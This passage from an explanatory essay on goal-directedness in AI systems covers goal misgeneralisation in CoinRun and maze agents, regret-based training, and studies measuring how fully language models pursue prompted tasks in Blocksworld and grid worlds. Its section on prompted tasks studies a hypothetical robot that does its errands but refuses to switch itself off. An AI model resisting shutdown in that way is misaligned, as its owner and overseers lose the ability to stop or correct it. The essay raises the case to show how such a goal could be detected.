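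For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best average by at most 0.01. If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may accept this mouse. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies training tends to find, and the CoinRun result shows that a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals is sometimes enough to prevent it.

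One remedy is to judge a policy by its worst levels rather than its average. A policy's *regret* in a level is how much less reward it gets there than the best policy would. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner but high regret when it is elsewhere. If a second program chooses training levels where the mouse's regret is highest, the mouse will often train on the rare levels that distinguish seeking cheese from seeking the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest possible will also be within *ε* of the best average reward on any mixture of levels in the class. The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside that class.

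The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to avoid the wrong goal in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The strongest method worked in every maze at every tested share above zero, but it relied on another program to calculate the best possible reward in each level.

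A more realistic version had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past results. In the maze with keys and chests, one such method did worse than ordinary training. The agent had rarely done well in the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do. All these methods also need a reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels, and designers who haven't thought of those levels may not have provided one.

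Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that uses no such reward. Their agent looked at levels with moved coins and produced two hypotheses about what its original reward had been for. A person chose one, and the agent then trained on moved coins using that hypothesis as its reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both hypotheses at once, it got the coin in 65.42%. Both results are better than the original agent's 59.13%, but the new agent also had extra practice on the kind of levels used in the test. The method is a commercial secret, and Armstrong and colleagues work for or with the company that owns it.

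### Language models stacking blocks

Observers had to infer the CoinRun agent's task from its behaviour because nobody told it what to do, whereas a language model usually gets its task in words. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and six colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its abilities to complete the task in its prompt. It uses the formula described earlier, which compares a model's improvement over chance with the largest improvement its abilities would allow.

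The models worked in a text version of Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. There were four tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically wrong by about 10%.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the exact heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
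- *Plan and execute*: work out the two towers and then build them, even though 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the job separately. For the first task, they asked the model just to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes measurement errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it measures as tallest.

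In a made-up example with five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 17.3, but its towers average 16.8. Its goal-directedness score is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.78.

Most of the eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 weren't fully goal-directed by this measure. All eight now have successors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, both so close to the maximum that the gap could have been chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general about each model.

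The most common weakness was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking more. More readings would have helped, because averaging four independent readings halves the typical error.

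High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they scored lower because they did no better than other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task but scored highly, because their results were about as good as their abilities allowed.

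Everitt and colleagues also varied how much the prompt encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability would have allowed.

A model might do worse on a larger task because it loses track of a long conversation. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the conversation's length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Poor planning might explain some of it, although the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

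The analysis also leaves out runs, mainly by the smaller models, that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps. On the task account, those runs are failures, so leaving them out could make a model seem more reliable than it is.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal square in small grids. This goal is easier to describe as a set of worlds than building the best tower. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two points. They tested ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model tried each grid ten times.

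The model chose less well in harder grids. On open floors, all of its moves were among the best available, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid had no significant effect, so the model's policy is robust to changes that leave the difficulty the same.

A model can choose good moves most of the time and still fail to complete the task. Each run was limited to one and a half times the length of the shortest route. If that route takes 20 moves, the limit is 30. If every bad move takes the model one step further from the goal, it can make at most five, because it needs five good moves to undo them and another 20 to cover the route. At least 83% of its moves must therefore be good. In the largest grids, the average was 78.7%, so a run with an average share of good moves could easily run out of moves before reaching the goal.

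When a locked door blocked the way, making the key a useful intermediate goal, the model fetched the key and reached the final goal in every run. The key also attracted it when there was no door, as described earlier. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% when the key was absent. With only about a hundred runs of each kind, the difference in how often it reached the goal could be due to chance.

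GPT-OSS-20B had more trouble when squares became visible only as it approached them. It returned to squares it had already visited, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from OpenAI, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell how far the failures came from a lack of ability. Including such grids in the environment class would lower the model's score whatever the reason for the failures.

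To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The network got about 70 to 75% of squares right. Its maps usually showed the goal and the model's position in roughly the right places, but they often marked neighbouring squares as well and showed walls poorly. On the 11-by-11 grids, a simpler, linear probe got 39.1% of squares right, compared with 75.7% for the network.

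Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against both the real grid and the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves that were optimal in the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
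| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

They conclude from the last column that many mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A robot that seeks food but hasn't detected a change in its controls would fail in a similar way. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards any given square. At every size, the real grid also predicted the model's moves at least as well as the map the model supposedly relied on.

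The decoded map predicted moves better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal. They think this shows that the model acts on an uncertain representation of the grid. They may be right, but allowing more positions always makes more moves count as optimal, even for a model that moves at random.

They also tried to predict the model's next moves from its activations. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about the grid but before it answered, their best decoder identified the first move 66.5% of the time. With activations from before the reasoning, it was right 41.5% of the time, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Exact sequences of five moves were easier to predict from the activations before the reasoning, but the decoder still got only 7.3% of them right, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to represent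 a rough plan first and then mainly its next move.

None of this proves that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues changed activations in a single layer, the model's choices didn't change. Changing activations across all the layers at once did affect its choices, but only at certain places in the text.

### Whose task does a prompted model complete?

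In both studies of language models, the experimenters chose the task and put it in the prompt. The same model would presumably build a different tower or move towards a different square if the prompt were different, just as the robot goes to whichever end of the corridor the lamp indicates.

A system that keeps the same task when its instructions change is a different case. Suppose a household robot receives four instructions on different days: fetch the post, water the plants, empty the dishwasher, and switch yourself off. The table compares three policies.

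| Policy | Does as it is told (of 4) | Is still on at the end (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every instruction | 4 | 3 |
| Do the errands but never switch off | 3 | 4 |
| Ignore every instruction and stay on | 0 | 4 |

The obedient robot is still on after three of the four instructions, but only because it has to be on to do the errands. To find out whether staying on is one of a robot's own tasks, its owner has to give it an instruction that staying on doesn't help it carry out.

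Instructions on which the two robots behave differently may be rare. If the owner asks for 99 errands for every request to switch off, the first robot obeys all 100 instructions and the second obeys 99. This is the same difficulty as training with very few distinguishing levels, except that here the instructions have to distinguish the tasks. The world-model theorem doesn't help, because its experimenter supplies every goal. MEG doesn't help either, unless someone thinks to measure whether the robot is still on.

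Some of the behaviour in the two studies may have been influenced by something other than the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the useless key attracted their model because keys usually mean progress in games, an association it could have learned in training. To test whether the model has a task of collecting keys that persists across instructions, an experimenter could tell it to avoid them. If it still picked them up, that would be much stronger evidence than a detour in a grid where it hadn't been told to avoid keys.

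Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. Their experiments tested only the goals in the prompts, so they don't show whether it does. If a model tries to keep the whole conversation short, it should take fewer readings of each block as the number of blocks goes up, and a prompt that asks for a long answer should reduce the effect.

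### Long tasks

Some evaluators measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, usually by how long a skilled person would need. A model that works for hours without being diverted has followed its instructions through many changes in its circumstances, which is evidence of goal-directed behaviour under those instructions. But each test has its own instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the model would pursue any one goal under all of them. For example, the obedient robot and the one that refuses to switch off could both finish a month of errands, so a test of that kind wouldn't distinguish them.

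A model can also become able to complete longer tasks solely because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task has many steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, it has about an even chance of finishing 138. The length of task it can complete has doubled, although its goals and its willingness to pursue them may not have changed.

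Conversely, a model that is able to finish a long task may stop early because it doesn't fully use that ability, as happened with measuring in Blocksworld. A test that records only whether the model finished can't distinguish this from a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues' method could, but only for tasks with parts that experimenters can test separately.

### Brittle and flexible pursuit

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith places goal pursuit on a spectrum from brittle to flexible. This is more informative than asking whether a trained system has goals, but a system's place on the spectrum depends on the task and on which conditions change. The CoinRun agent is flexible about reaching the right-hand end, since it gets past unfamiliar arrangements of monsters and obstacles, but brittle about getting the coin, since it fails when the coin is moved. GPT-OSS-20B can handle a rotated grid and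 a locked door but not hidden squares.

Flexibility in reaching a goal is also different from keeping the same goal. A language model may find many ways to do what its prompt asks, then pursue the opposite goal just as well when the prompt changes. The CoinRun agent has far fewer abilities, but no prompt can redirect it, so it will keep running to the right until somebody retrains it.
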